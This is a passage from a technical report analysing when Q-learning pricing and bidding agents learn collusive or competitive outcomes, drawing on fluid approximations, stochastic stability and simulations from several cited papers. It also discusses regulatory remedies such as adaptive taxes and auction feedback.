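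After a long lopsided phase, the agents went into lasting oscillations instead of falling to the predicted 23% cooperation. Goll and colleagues traced the oscillations to δ. At τ = 1, the rest point becomes unstable once δ exceeds about 0.75. Suppose Bob starts to cooperate more. Both of Alice's actions now have higher payoffs, but because she mostly defects, she learns this first about defecting and defects even more. Bob's payoffs then fall, and his estimate for defecting falls fastest, so he cooperates still more. Eventually the two swap roles. When Goll and colleagues set δ to 0, play reached the rest point.

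The same feedback operates in the shared-pool game. Linearising the corrected equation around the rest point at *g* = 1.8 shows that the point is stable for every δ when τ = 1 and unstable for every δ when τ = 0.1 (computed here). A pair of ordinary Q-learners would therefore not settle at the forecast 12% cooperation at τ = 0.1, because any small difference between them would grow.

Michael Kaisers and Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equation. In frequency-adjusted Q-learning, the agent divides its learning rate by the probability of the action it just played. An action with a probability of 1% is updated a hundredth as often as if the agent always played it, but each update is a hundred times larger, so all Q-values move at the same average speed. Bloembergen and colleagues report two independent proofs that such learners end up near Nash equilibria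 in two-player, two-action games as the temperature falls. For very rare actions, the division can push the learning rate above 1, which makes the estimate overshoot. A practical version therefore multiplies the learning rate α by the smaller of β/pᵢ and 1, where β is a constant below 1. The Q-values of actions with probability below β still lag behind.

Batch learning also restores the match. The agents hold their probabilities fixed for *K* rounds and then update each Q-value using its average error. According to Goll and colleagues, earlier work by Barfuss found good agreement with the equation for *K* between roughly 1,000 and 10,000, but not for smaller batches. A seller that retrains its program overnight on thousands of transactions may therefore be easier to forecast than one whose program adjusts after every sale, even if both use Q-learning.

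### Cycles and chaos with more actions or players

Play is guaranteed to settle only because there are just two probabilities to track. With more, play can circle forever or become chaotic even as the set of possible states shrinks in volume. In chaotic play, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until the path is unpredictable. Two sellers with fifteen prices each, as in Calvano's simulations, have 28 independent probabilities.

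Learning agents can behave chaotically with only three actions each. Sato and Crutchfield studied two agents playing rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs for ties that could differ between the agents. When the agents had perfect memory and the game was zero-sum, some starting points led to regular motion and others to chaos. When the agents forgot slowly and one received 0.5 for a tie, the outcome depended on the other's payoff for a tie. Play approached a repeating cycle when that payoff was 0.025 and was chaotic when it was −0.365. Chaos occurred over a significant part of the range they tested.

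Adding a third player can also cause chaos, even if each player has only two actions. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) gives an example in which three players, each interacting with both others, behave chaotically under the plain replicator equation. Exploration can make the dynamics more or less stable. In rock-paper-scissors, Chakraborty and colleagues found that mistakes can produce cycles and chaos, but can also suppress chaos and lead players to the Nash equilibrium.

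None of these games is a pricing game. Rock-paper-scissors has circular incentives built in, and the three-player payoffs were constructed as a counterexample. These games show that a forecaster cannot assume prices will settle, but they give little idea of how often prices in real pricing games would fail to settle. If the dynamics were chaotic, a forecaster could not predict the price at a particular date but might still be able to predict average prices. Sato and Crutchfield note that, for agents with perfect memory, the time average of play is the Nash equilibrium as long as no action's probability approaches zero.

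### Using the equation to design a tax

Norman, an Oxford economist, applied the replicator equation to two firms that learn which pricing rule to use. A pricing rule sets a price from observed features of the market, such as a rival's recent price cuts, so it can include punishment for those cuts. The firms update by Cross learning, and between updates they play an infinitely repeated game using their current rules.

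Norman proved that if the firms initially give every rule positive probability, any rest point that persists as the steps shrink is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium for players with private information, in this case about their own profits. The result does not show that learning will reach a rest point. It also does not show whether prices will be high, since collusion and competition can both be equilibria here.

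To see which one firms would learn, Norman simulated a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.4 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 0.5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0.1 for being exploited. The firms chose among all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, in 100 runs of 50,000 updates. With full-size steps, they ended up spread across many strategies, including combinations that were not equilibria. With steps a hundredth of that size, nearly all the weight fell on grim trigger. Norman reads this as evidence that even very simple learners collude readily.

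The set-up favours this result, however. Payoffs are long-run averages, so the one-off gain from betraying a grim-trigger firm does not affect them. Two grim-trigger firms also cooperate only if both start by cooperating. From a random start they average 0.256, a profit gain Δ of just 0.28 (computed here). Norman leaves to future work the question of why the firms settle on grim trigger.

Norman's remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges each firm for the harm it does to others. A regulator normally needs to know the best outcome to set such a tax, but Norman's scheme, adapted from the economist William Sandholm, instead uses the harm that each rule causes at the firms' current probabilities, and updates the tax as they learn. Each firm then gains from a change exactly when society does. Norman proved that with small enough steps the firms get arbitrarily close to the social optimum with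 high probability, provided total welfare is a concave function of their probabilities. In practice, this means that society must prefer a mixture of pricing rules to all firms using the same one. Norman thinks this is plausible if an algorithm colludes more easily with a copy of itself than with a different algorithm.

In the simulated market, Norman assumed that high prices also cause waste equal to half of what the firms gain from them. After tax, each firm's payoff is the negative of this waste (computed here), so neither gains from a high price. With the tax, the firms mostly learned to always defect, and the probability of both using grim trigger fell to 0.012.

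A flat tax on profits could backfire by making high prices more frequent. Yang and colleagues point out that the tax works like a higher temperature because it shrinks the differences between payoffs. In the shared-pool game at τ = 0.1, a 50% tax would raise cooperation (for sellers, charging high prices) at the rest point from 12% to 27% (computed here).

Norman's scheme requires the regulator to know how each pricing rule affects the other firm's profit, and to see the probabilities with which firms choose their rules as well as the prices they charge. Norman suggests a platform to which firms submit their strategies, as advertisers do in Google's ad auctions. The guarantee does not carry over to Q-learners that never stop exploring, because the exploration term keeps pulling them away from Nash equilibria. Their exploration would have to fade over time.

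## Forecasting memoryless agents that explore at random

The Boltzmann equation relies on choice probabilities that change smoothly with the Q-values, but an ε-greedy agent's probabilities jump when one Q-value overtakes the other. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore wrote equations for the Q-values themselves. They forecast that two agents with no memory can end up cooperating most of the time in the shared-pool game, which is roughly the reverse of the Boltzmann forecast.

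### The expected update in each region

Banchio and Mantegazza use a fluid approximation, which replaces each random update with its expected value. To justify this, they imagine fitting *n* times as many rounds into each unit of time and making each update *n* times smaller. As *n* grows, the random path of the Q-values approaches the solution of a deterministic equation over any fixed stretch of time. They expect the approximation to suit online markets, where programs make decisions very often and each decision has little effect.

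The proof requires behaviour that doesn't jump, so they divide the possible Q-values into four regions, according to which action Alice rates higher and which Bob rates higher. Inside a region, each Q-value follows

dQᵢ/dt = α pᵢ [uᵢ + δ max Q − Qᵢ]

As before, uᵢ is the average payoff from action *i*. The agent plays action *i* with probability pᵢ, which is 1 − ε/2 for the higher-rated action and ε/2 for the other. Goll and colleagues' corrected equation for Boltzmann agents has the same form, but in that equation pᵢ changes continuously.

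The full system is often chaotic. To make it tractable, Banchio and Mantegazza assume that Alice and Bob start with identical Q-values. The averaged equations then keep the Q-values identical, so at any moment both agents prefer cooperating or both prefer defecting.

The table shows what happens at *g* = 1.8 and ε = 0.1 when both actions have a Q-value of about 3.51 per period (computed here from their equations). This per-period value is the Q-value times 1 − δ, so the Q-value is about 35.1 at δ = 0.9.

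| Both agents prefer | Action | Share of rounds played | Average payoff | Change in its Q-value per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating | Cooperate | 95% | 3.51 | +0.0006α |
| Cooperating | Defect | 5% | 3.71 | +0.010α |
| Defecting | Cooperate | 5% | 1.89 | −0.08α |
| Defecting | Defect | 95% | 2.09 | −1.35α |

While both agents prefer cooperating, the Q-value for defecting slowly catches up with the Q-value for cooperating, because defecting earns 0.2 more on average. Once it is higher, both agents switch to defecting. They now earn about 2 per round, less than 3.51, and the Q-value for defecting drops by 1.35α per round. Cooperating would earn them even less, but they try it in only 5% of rounds, so its Q-value drops by 0.08α per round. Cooperating soon has the higher Q-value again.

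### Sliding along the boundary

On both sides of the boundary where the two Q-values are equal, the equations push the agents back towards it, so their Q-values slide along it. Banchio and Mantegazza describe this motion with a convention from the mathematician A. F. Filippov, which averages the equations from the two sides using weights that keep the Q-values equal. They interpret the weights as the fractions of time the agents spend preferring each action.

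In the running case, relative to the Q-value for cooperating, the Q-value for defecting rises by 0.0094α per round while the agents prefer cooperating and falls by 1.27α per round while they prefer defecting. One round of joint defection therefore undoes about 134 rounds of drift. The agents prefer cooperating in 134 of every 135 rounds, or 99.3% of the time (computed here; the paper's formula for the time share gives the same figure).

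The two Q-values also move together along the boundary. They fall when above 3.509 per period and rise when slightly below it, so they settle there. Banchio and Mantegazza call this a pseudo-steady state. It isn't an ordinary rest point, because the equations for agents that prefer cooperating would not come to rest there by themselves. If the agents never switched, the Q-value for cooperating would approach 35.1 and the one for defecting 35.3, which would make them switch.

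Random exploration slightly lowers actual cooperation. Each agent cooperates in about 94% of rounds, and both cooperate in about 90%. The normalised profit gain Δ is also about 94% (figures computed here).

### Spontaneous coupling

Real learners take steps of finite size, which turns the single point into a cycle of irregular length. Suppose both agents have been cooperating. Alice's occasional random defections earn high rewards, so she eventually rates defecting higher and starts to do it regularly. Bob, who is still cooperating, now gets 1.8 instead of 3.6, so his Q-value for cooperating falls quickly and he starts defecting too. Both then get 2 per round, and their Q-values for defecting fall until they return to cooperation at nearly the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the agents' Q-values move together even though they explore independently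 and never observe each other's actions.

Alice would earn 0.2 more by defecting in any round, whatever Bob did. Her Q-values don't reflect this because Bob is more likely to defect in the rounds when she does. About 12% of the rounds in which she defects fall in periods when Bob also prefers defecting, compared with 0.04% of the rounds in which she cooperates. As a result, her average payoff is 3.51 whether she defects or cooperates (computed here).

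An authority that saw only prices could easily mistake the cycle for a cartel with occasional price wars. Banchio and Mantegazza say that the path of play is indistinguishable from that of firms that see each other's actions imperfectly and sustain high prices by punishing suspected cheating. They argue that the cycle should count as collusion, although it fails Harrington's test because the agents have no memory.

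In their main simulations, Banchio and Mantegazza ran 100 pairs of agents for 100,000 periods at each of 11 values of *g* between 1 and 2, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9. The agents started with random Q-values higher than any real payoffs could produce. A run counted as having learned the Nash equilibrium if both agents defected in more than half of the last 20,000 periods. This happened only at low values of *g*. At high values the agents cooperated, with repeated episodes of defection.

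Banchio and Mantegazza call the match between the predicted and simulated time shares very close. But in the sample runs they plot, agents seem to have preferred cooperating no more than about 90% of the time, against a forecast of 99% at *g* = 1.8. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the gap to differences that always arise between two simulated agents. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, explain how these differences arise. The fluid approximation moves Q-values by their expected change, whereas a real agent updates on what actually happened to it. With α = 0.05, if Bob defects at random, Alice's Q-value for cooperating falls by about 0.086 and takes 19 rounds of mutual cooperation to recover (computed here). Bob suffers no such loss, so their Q-values are no longer identical.

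### How much exploration prevents it

Banchio and Mantegazza's main theorem states that the cooperative rest point exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

(A sketch of the proof in the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) At higher exploration rates, agents with identical starts end up defecting wherever they start. The condition comes from the formula for the rest point's per-period value:

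1 + g + √((g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2))

As ε rises, the expression under the outer square root shrinks, reaching zero at the threshold. Above the threshold, no point on the boundary balances the two sides.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same threshold, ε < 1 − √(c/b), for a game where a player who cooperates loses *c* and gives the other player *b*. In the shared-pool game, a player who invests loses 2 − *g* and gives the other player *g*, so the two formulas agree. Cooperation survives more exploration when *c* is small relative to *b*, because the extra payoff from defecting is then small and agents take longer to notice it.

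| g | Exploration rate above which cooperation disappears | Time spent preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

The values in the table are our own calculations from Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas. At ε = 0.1, the cooperative rest point exists only when *g* is above about 1.105. At *g* = 1.8, agents would have to choose at random in two-thirds of rounds before they were certain to learn to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza note that researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less.

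Raising ε would also be a poor remedy in a real market, because a random price may well be high. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports simulations of two memoryless sellers choosing among 20 prices. As ε rose, the collusion index first fell because the sellers learned less collusive strategies, then rose because they picked high prices at random more often.

The learning rate α and the discount factor δ don't appear in the threshold or the time share. According to the approximation, α affects only how fast the agents learn, and δ affects only the scale of the Q-values and the path they take. (Xu and Zhao found that the forecast fits simulations much less well at other parameter values.)

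### Starting values and escape from defection

Agents can settle on defection even below the threshold. At *g* = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the defecting rest point has Q-values of 20.9 for defecting and 20.7 for cooperating (computed here). Which rest point the agents reach depends on where they start.

Agents that initially rate cooperating higher always end up at the cooperative rest point. For agents that start by defecting, a higher initial Q-value for defecting can lead to cooperation. If both agents start with Q-values of 15 for cooperating and 25 for defecting, they defect forever, but if the value for defecting starts at 40, they end up cooperating (computed here). This is because the update for any action includes the discounted value of the best action, so while the Q-value for defecting is still high, each random attempt at cooperating raises the Q-value for cooperating. The two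 values meet at about 23. Optimistic starting values, which programmers often choose to encourage early experimentation, therefore favour cooperation in this game.

Banchio and Mantegazza tested this by varying both starting Q-values from 15 to 40 in steps of 1 and running 50 pairs of agents from each combination. They counted a run as cooperative if the agents cooperated more than half of the time. All runs that started in the predicted basin of attraction of cooperation were cooperative. The theory predicts defection from the other starting points, but some, though not all, of those runs were cooperative too. The scale on their map of the results runs from about 70% to 100%, which suggests that most pairs cooperated even from these points and that the approximation greatly overpredicts defection.

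Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, points out that agents cannot leave a bad start in the continuous limit because that limit rules out simultaneous experiments. In actual play at ε = 0.1, two defecting agents both cooperate by chance about once in 400 rounds. Each time, the Q-value for cooperating rises by about 0.086 at α = 0.05. The gap to close is 0.2, so about three such coincidences in quick succession can be enough (computed here). Much smaller steps would require far more coincidences in a row.

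Compte also finds that low-payoff phases can be hard to leave, especially if separate random shocks affect each agent's payoffs. If players can give their programs a fixed bias towards one action, the biases they choose in equilibrium may strongly favour cooperation. A program biased slightly towards cooperation earns somewhat less in high-payoff phases but gets trapped in mutual defection less often.

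### Agents that start or behave differently

If Alice and Bob start with different Q-values, all four regions matter and the agents have no cooperative rest point on the boundary. When Alice defects and Bob still cooperates, she earns an average of 3.71 per round. This is more than her Q-value of 3.51, so she has no reason to switch back until Bob starts defecting too. Play becomes chaotic, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different paths.

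The averages are easier to predict than the path. In one long trajectory Banchio and Mantegazza analysed, the agents' Q-values stayed within 0.5% of each other over 90% of the time. When they repeated their simulations with unequal optimistic starts, cooperation was less frequent but followed similar cycles and varied similarly with *g*. Forecasters should therefore not take the 99% figure too literally, but the mechanism does not depend on identical starts.

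Unequal exploration rates are more damaging to cooperation. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, shows that when only one agent explores, the other eventually settles on defection and cooperation fails. In simulations where both explore, the agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting pays, and it exploits its opponent until the opponent catches up. This gives each player a reason to raise its exploration rate. Conjeaud proves that when both players choose their rates in advance to maximise long-run payoffs, every equilibrium still pays both of them more than the one-shot Nash equilibrium. That partly answers the objection that firms might have no incentive to use such algorithms, although the players in the model can choose only the exploration rate and must use Q-learning.

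The timing of price changes also matters. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* describes two sellers choosing between two prices. They changed prices simultaneously for 100,000 rounds, then at different times. After the switch, they failed to coordinate on the price that was better for both. We would expect this from the mechanism, since a seller that returns to the high price alone loses money until its rival follows. Real sellers rarely reprice at the same moment, so simulations with simultaneous moves may overstate this kind of collusion.

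### Why equal learning speeds remove the effect

The cycle depends on agents learning slowly about the action they rarely play. Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for a broad class of learning rules, not just Q-learning. In any prisoner's dilemma, some combinations of unequal learning speeds produce a cooperative pseudo-steady state. If one action is best whatever the others do, an agent that learns about all its actions at the same speed always learns to play it, even if the others use different algorithms.

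The shared-pool game shows why. Suppose that after each round the agent works out what the other action would have earned and updates both Q-values. Defecting would always have earned 2 − *g* more, and the term δ max Q is the same for both actions. The gap *G* between the Q-values for defecting and cooperating therefore changes by

G ← (1 − α) G + α (2 − g)

The value an agent assigns to defecting minus the value it assigns to cooperating approaches 2 − *g* deterministically from any starting point. At *g* = 1.8 and α = 0.05, an agent that initially rates cooperating 5 points higher would switch permanently to defecting after 64 rounds (computed here).

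This also helps explain the conflict with the Boltzmann forecast. In this game, a Boltzmann agent with a temperature of about 0.068 would cooperate 5% of the time at its rest point, and an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 plays its lower-rated action equally often. Yet the forecast is 5% cooperation from any start for the Boltzmann agent and 94% from favourable starts for the ε-greedy agent (computed here). The 2003 Boltzmann equation assumes that the agent updates all actions at the same speed, and under that assumption an ε-greedy agent would learn to defect too.

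The jump in behaviour also matters. One-at-a-time updates do not move a Boltzmann agent's rest point, because each Q-value there must still be correct on average. But at the ε-greedy boundary, the Q-values are wrong on both sides and the errors cancel over time. Because the exploration rule and the update rule can each reverse the forecast, a forecaster who knows only that two programs use Q-learning cannot tell whether to expect high or low prices.

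An agent that cannot work out what its other actions would have earned can instead use Kaisers and Tuyls's frequency adjustment to equalise how fast it learns about each action.

In games without a single best action, Banchio and Mantegazza show that agents with equal learning speeds and a low exploration rate can learn only actions that survive the repeated elimination of dominated ones. They apply this to a market that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had simulated, where two sellers of identical goods with a unit cost of 2 choose among 100 prices up to 10. Only the two lowest prices above cost, about 2.03 and 2.13, survive. In the simulations, sellers learned to compete when they updated their estimates for every price, but kept prices high when they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged.

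### Giving bidders feedback

Online auctions can have a similar problem. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose Q-learners chose which of three keywords to bid on. Each advertiser had one keyword that suited it best, and the third was neutral. Bidding on all three was always best for an advertiser, whatever the other did. Yet in 18 of 50 runs, both learned to avoid bidding on the other's best keyword. This raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round, at the auctioneer's expense.

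The auctioneer can respond by telling bidders enough to work out what other bids would have earned. In a single-item auction, the minimum bid that would have won is sufficient, and Google already reports it to bidders in its display-advertising auctions. With two ad slots for sale, a losing bidder needs only the two winning bids. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that for any auction in which honest bidding is always best, the least revealing feedback that works is a list of the outcomes the bidder could have obtained by bidding differently. They prefer this to publishing every bid, because publishing them all might help bidders collude in other ways. The remedy works only if the bidders' programs use the feedback, and an auctioneer may be unable to check whether they do.

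Updating every action is also harder for ordinary sellers. A shop that charged 20 would have to know how many customers it would have had at 18, which depends on its rival's price and on demand. And the guarantee is weaker when a game has several equilibria. Xu and Zhao prove that updating every action leads to the Nash equilibrium in a class of price-competition games that have only one. They contrast this with Decarolis and co-authors' simulations of an advertising auction with three unequal bidders and several equilibria, in which updating every action made bidders compete less.

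## Separating the long-run forecast from the time it takes

The fluid approximation forecasts cooperation in the shared-pool game for agents that take very small steps, over a finite time. If the agents play for much longer, a series of random moves can tip them from cooperation into defection or back again. The long-run forecast then depends on which switch is more likely. Evolutionary game theorists worked out how to make this comparison in the early 1990s. For ε-greedy sellers without memory, the long-run forecast is low prices, but prices can take so long to fall that buyers would never benefit.

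### Rare mistakes select among stable states

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small group of mutants. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) pointed out that this test does not capture long-run stability when random disturbances keep happening, and proposed stochastic stability instead. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays positive as the disturbances become very rare. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studied finite populations in which mutations can occur in every period, and found that these mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive.

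Suppose 30 hunters in a stag hunt each do whatever currently pays best, except that each makes a mistake with a small probability ε. Hunting stag pays only if more than two-thirds of the population does it. If everyone hunts stag, 11 simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the population to hare, but switching it back takes 21. The probabilities of these switches are of order ε¹¹ and ε²¹, so as ε shrinks, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare (computed here). Hunting hare is therefore stochastically stable, even though everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag.

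### The first applications to Q-learning

*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) applies the same kind of reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. The agents have no memory, ignore future payoffs and use a learning rate α of 1, so each action's Q-value is its most recent payoff.

For example, Alice and Bob are cooperating in the shared-pool game at *g* = 1.8 with normalised payoffs, and each has a Q-value of 0.9 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting. Alice defects at random and gets 1, while Bob gets 0. Both now rate defecting higher, so both defect and get 0.1. Alice's Q-value for cooperating is still 0.9, so she goes back to cooperating, gets 0 and returns to defecting. From then on both defect until they happen to cooperate in the same round.

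A single random move therefore ends cooperation, but restoring it takes two simultaneous random moves. Under ε-greedy exploration, the first event has probability of order ε and the second of order ε², so defection prevails in the long run whatever the payoffs. For small ε, the agents mutually cooperate about ε/4 of the time, or 0.25% at ε = 0.01 (computed here from the transition probabilities).

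Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent is less likely to try an action the further its Q-value falls below that of the best action. Leaving cooperation means choosing an action whose Q-value is 0.8 lower. Leaving defection takes two moves, but each has a gap of only 0.1, for a total of 0.2. As the temperature τ approaches zero, leaving defection therefore becomes far more likely than leaving cooperation, and the agents end up cooperating. In general, Boltzmann agents end up cooperating if *R* − *P* > 2(*P* − *S*), where *R*, *P* and *S* are the reward, punishment and sucker payoffs. In the shared-pool game this means *g* > 1.5 (computed here).

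Both forecasts are the opposite of those for very small α, where ε-greedy agents could cooperate and Boltzmann agents defected. Waltman and Kaymak also simulated agents with lower learning rates. One of their four payoff sets, 0, 1, 9 and 10, is the shared-pool game at *g* = 1.8 with the normalised payoffs multiplied by ten. The table shows how many of 50 pairs were cooperating after 500,000 rounds, during which exploration gradually faded.

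| Learning rate α | ε-greedy pairs cooperating | Boltzmann pairs cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |

The ε-greedy results fit the fluid approximation at α = 0.05 and the stochastic-stability forecast at α = 1. The Boltzmann pairs cooperated at every learning rate, contrary to the 2003 equation's prediction. Their final temperature corresponds to τ = 0.1 in the dollar version of the game. At that temperature, the equation's rest point is unstable when agents update one action at a time, as these did.

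Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, extended the analysis to any learning rate α and derived a formula for whether agents learn to cooperate or defect, given α and the payoffs. That work still covered only two actions and a discount factor δ of zero.

### Why only the lowest price survives

Xu and Zhao allow many actions and any δ below 1. In their class of games, two players choose from the same ranked list of actions, as when two sellers set prices. Both sellers earn more at a higher shared price, but at every shared price above the lowest, a seller can gain by undercutting. The higher-priced seller always gets the same minimum payoff, and a seller is never worse off when its rival raises its price. The only Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the lowest price. The class includes the prisoner's dilemma, the Bertrand model and auctions in which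 the winner pays its own bid, the rival's bid or a mixture. It excludes markets in which a higher-priced seller keeps some of its customers, although Xu and Zhao say a companion paper extends the analysis to them.

Without exploration, any shared price can last forever. In the earlier example with 100 buyers and a unit cost of 10, let δ = 0.9. If both sellers charge 20, each earns 500 per round, and the Q-value for that price settles at 5,000. Undercutting to 18 would earn 800 and give a new estimate of 800 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 5,300. But if the Q-value for 18 is 4,000, neither seller ever tries it. Xu and Zhao prove that play without exploration always settles with both sellers charging the same price. Unequal prices cannot last, because the seller with the higher price sells nothing and its Q-value for that price falls until it switches.

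With rare ε-greedy exploration, the only stochastically stable state is the Nash state, in which both sellers rate the lowest price highest and have accurate Q-values for the others. A seller that raises its price alone sells nothing and goes back, so leaving the Nash state takes at least two simultaneous random moves. Play can reach the Nash state from any other resting state through a series of single random moves, settling after each one. Xu and Zhao apply Young's 1993 theorem, which identifies the stochastically stable states by counting the random moves needed to get from one resting state to another. Since two simultaneous random moves are far rarer than one, the sellers spend almost all their time at the lowest price as ε approaches zero.

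The hard part of the proof is showing that the chain exists. A seller that tries a price of 18 while its rival charges 20 wins every buyer and comes to prefer 18. The rival then sells nothing until it cuts its own price, perhaps to 16, and so on. This would lead straight to the lowest price if the Q-values for low prices were accurate, but they are often too high. A seller may then switch to a low price, win the whole market and still earn less than the Q-value implied. The Q-value for that price falls, and both sellers go back to higher prices. Prices repeatedly step down and jump back up, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle.

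The Q-values do not repeat in the same way. While a seller keeps charging its best-rated price, only that price's Q-value changes. If the seller later abandons the price, its Q-value must have fallen below that of another price, which had not changed. Each cycle therefore reduces the excess in the Q-values of low prices. To capture this progress, Xu and Zhao rank states first by the Q-values of the lowest prices and then, if those are equal, by the price the sellers are charging.

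Exploration can also restore the excess. Suppose both sellers are charging 20 and one of them randomly tries 12. It earns only 200, less than the usual 500, but the new estimate is 200 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,700. Charging 12 permanently would be worth at most 2,000, even if the seller won every buyer (computed here). The estimate is higher because it includes the value of returning to 20 in the next round. Repeated trials push the Q-value for 12 towards 4,700, and the next price war has to bring it down again.

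Random moves can start a price war or undo the progress made by earlier ones. The proof only has to show that some possible sequence of moves reaches the lowest price, so it can use one in which a single seller explores while the other's inflated Q-values steadily fall. Such a sequence may be extremely unlikely when both sellers explore at random.

### A random walk towards the Nash price

Xu and Zhao estimate how long the fall takes by treating it as a random walk. The walk starts at position 0 and ends at position *L*, the Nash state. At each step it moves forward with probability *p*, moves back with probability *q* and otherwise stays put. (At position 0 it cannot move back.) One step represents 1/ε rounds, the average interval between one agent's random moves. The expected number of steps is

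H = L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)ᴸ − 1]

when *p* and *q* differ, and L(L + 1)/(2p) when they are equal.

To derive this, let dₗ be the expected time to reach position *l* + 1 for the first time, starting from *l*. From position 0, it is 1/p. From any later position, the walk may first move back and have to return, so dₗ = 1/p + (q/p) dₗ₋₁. Summing these times gives the formula. If *q* is larger than *p*, each advance takes longer than the one before.

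For example, a walk of length 20 takes about 180 steps on average with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, but about 99,500 with the probabilities reversed. At ε = 0.00001, these times correspond to 18 million and about 10 billion rounds. Doubling the length to 40 roughly doubles the expected time in the first case, to 380 steps, but raises it to 332 million steps in the second (all figures computed for this report).

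Xu and Zhao fitted the model to simulations of two sellers with zero costs and 100 possible prices between 0.1 and 1. To make an exploration rate of only 10⁻¹⁰ feasible, they simulated play in detail after each random move and used a formula to skip the long stretches in which both sellers repeated the same price. The fitted model explained about 99% of variation in the logarithm of the convergence time.

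The time sellers took to reach the Nash price also depended on what they could explore. When both explored at random, they did not reach it within the computing limit in 7% of the parameter settings, and the slowest setting in which they did took an average of 6.1 billion steps. The slowest setting took about 140,000 steps when only one seller explored. Stopping even one seller from trying unprofitable prices made *p* larger than *q*, so the walk tended to move towards the Nash price.

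### How patience and learning speed change the delay

General results on the speed of such processes don't depend on the learning rate or discount factor, so Xu and Zhao estimated the effects of both from their simulations. They split each Q-learning update into two parts. The first has weight α(1 − δ) and moves the Q-value towards the value of earning the latest payoff forever. The second has weight αδ and moves it towards the seller's highest Q-value, which is how trying a bad price can raise that price's Q-value. In the fitted model, a smaller first weight makes the walk longer, and a larger second weight raises both *p* and *q*, but *q* more.

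A higher δ does both, so it greatly increases the delay. The table shows values computed here from the fitted formulas for two sellers that explore at random with α = 0.15.

| Discount factor δ | Length L | Forward p | Backward q | Expected steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 620 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 390,000 |
| 0.9 | 82 | 0.084 | 0.113 | 7 trillion |

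The last figure is far beyond what Xu and Zhao could simulate, and small errors in *p* and *q* would change it enormously. But the differences between the rows are large enough to matter in practice. If sellers change prices every minute and explore 1% of the time, and the model still holds at that exploration rate, prices would take about six weeks to reach the Nash level at δ = 0.5 and about 75 years at δ = 0.8 (computed here).

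Fading exploration can stop the process. Under the common schedule ε = exp(−βt), an agent explores about 1/β times in total, or a million times at β = 10⁻⁶ (computed here). A pair of agents that needs many more steps than that will usually stop exploring while prices are still high, and those prices become permanent.

The effect of α is harder to predict. Lowering it makes the walk longer, because the agents correct their Q-values more slowly, but it also weakens the re-inflation of low prices. At δ = 0.75, the fitted formulas give about 35,000 steps at α = 0.15 and 12 million at α = 0.05. The expected time then falls to about 330,000 steps at α = 0.01, because *p* exceeds *q*, and rises again to 800,000 at α = 0.005 (computed here). Xu and Zhao's simulations show the same pattern at δ = 0.75. At δ = 0.5 and 0.25, lowering α only slows convergence.

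### The order of limits

Xu and Zhao also tested the fluid approximation on the shared-pool game, using parameters other than those in Banchio and Mantegazza's main simulations. They measured how often agents preferred cooperating in the last fifth of each run.

The approximation predicts that less exploration leads to more cooperation, and over a wider range of *g*. But when Xu and Zhao cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.99, cooperation appeared only when *g* was at least about 1.6. The approximation also predicts that δ has no effect on the share of time spent cooperating. In the simulations, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 at ε = 0.1 substantially reduced cooperation when *g* was 1.6 or less. A smaller α should bring agents closer to the approximation, but at ε = 0.00001, cutting α from 0.05 to 0.005 restricted cooperation to *g* above about 1.8.

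The two theories' forecasts differ because the theories take limits in a different order. The fluid approximation holds ε fixed and shrinks α. Each random move then barely changes the Q-values, so only the average effect of many moves matters. A run of bad luck large enough to end cooperation becomes vanishingly unlikely over any fixed period. Stochastic stability instead holds α fixed and shrinks ε. The agents then have time to settle after each random move, so a few moves can make them defect, and the forecast covers an unlimited period.

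Real agents have a positive learning rate (α) and a positive exploration rate (ε), so a forecaster has to judge which limit is closer. At α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the Q-value of an action that an agent keeps playing takes about 138 rounds to close half the gap to its final value (computed here). At ε = 0.1, each agent makes about 14 random choices in that time, so averaging them is reasonable. At ε = 0.00001, an agent makes one random choice every 100,000 rounds on average, so each choice usually has its full effect before the next.

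This also limits what we can conclude about the fluid approximation from Xu and Zhao's last test. Even at α = 0.005, the learning rate was 500 times the exploration rate ε. The result shows that lowering α is not enough to make the approximation accurate when exploration is very rare, but it does not contradict a theorem in which α goes to zero while ε stays fixed.

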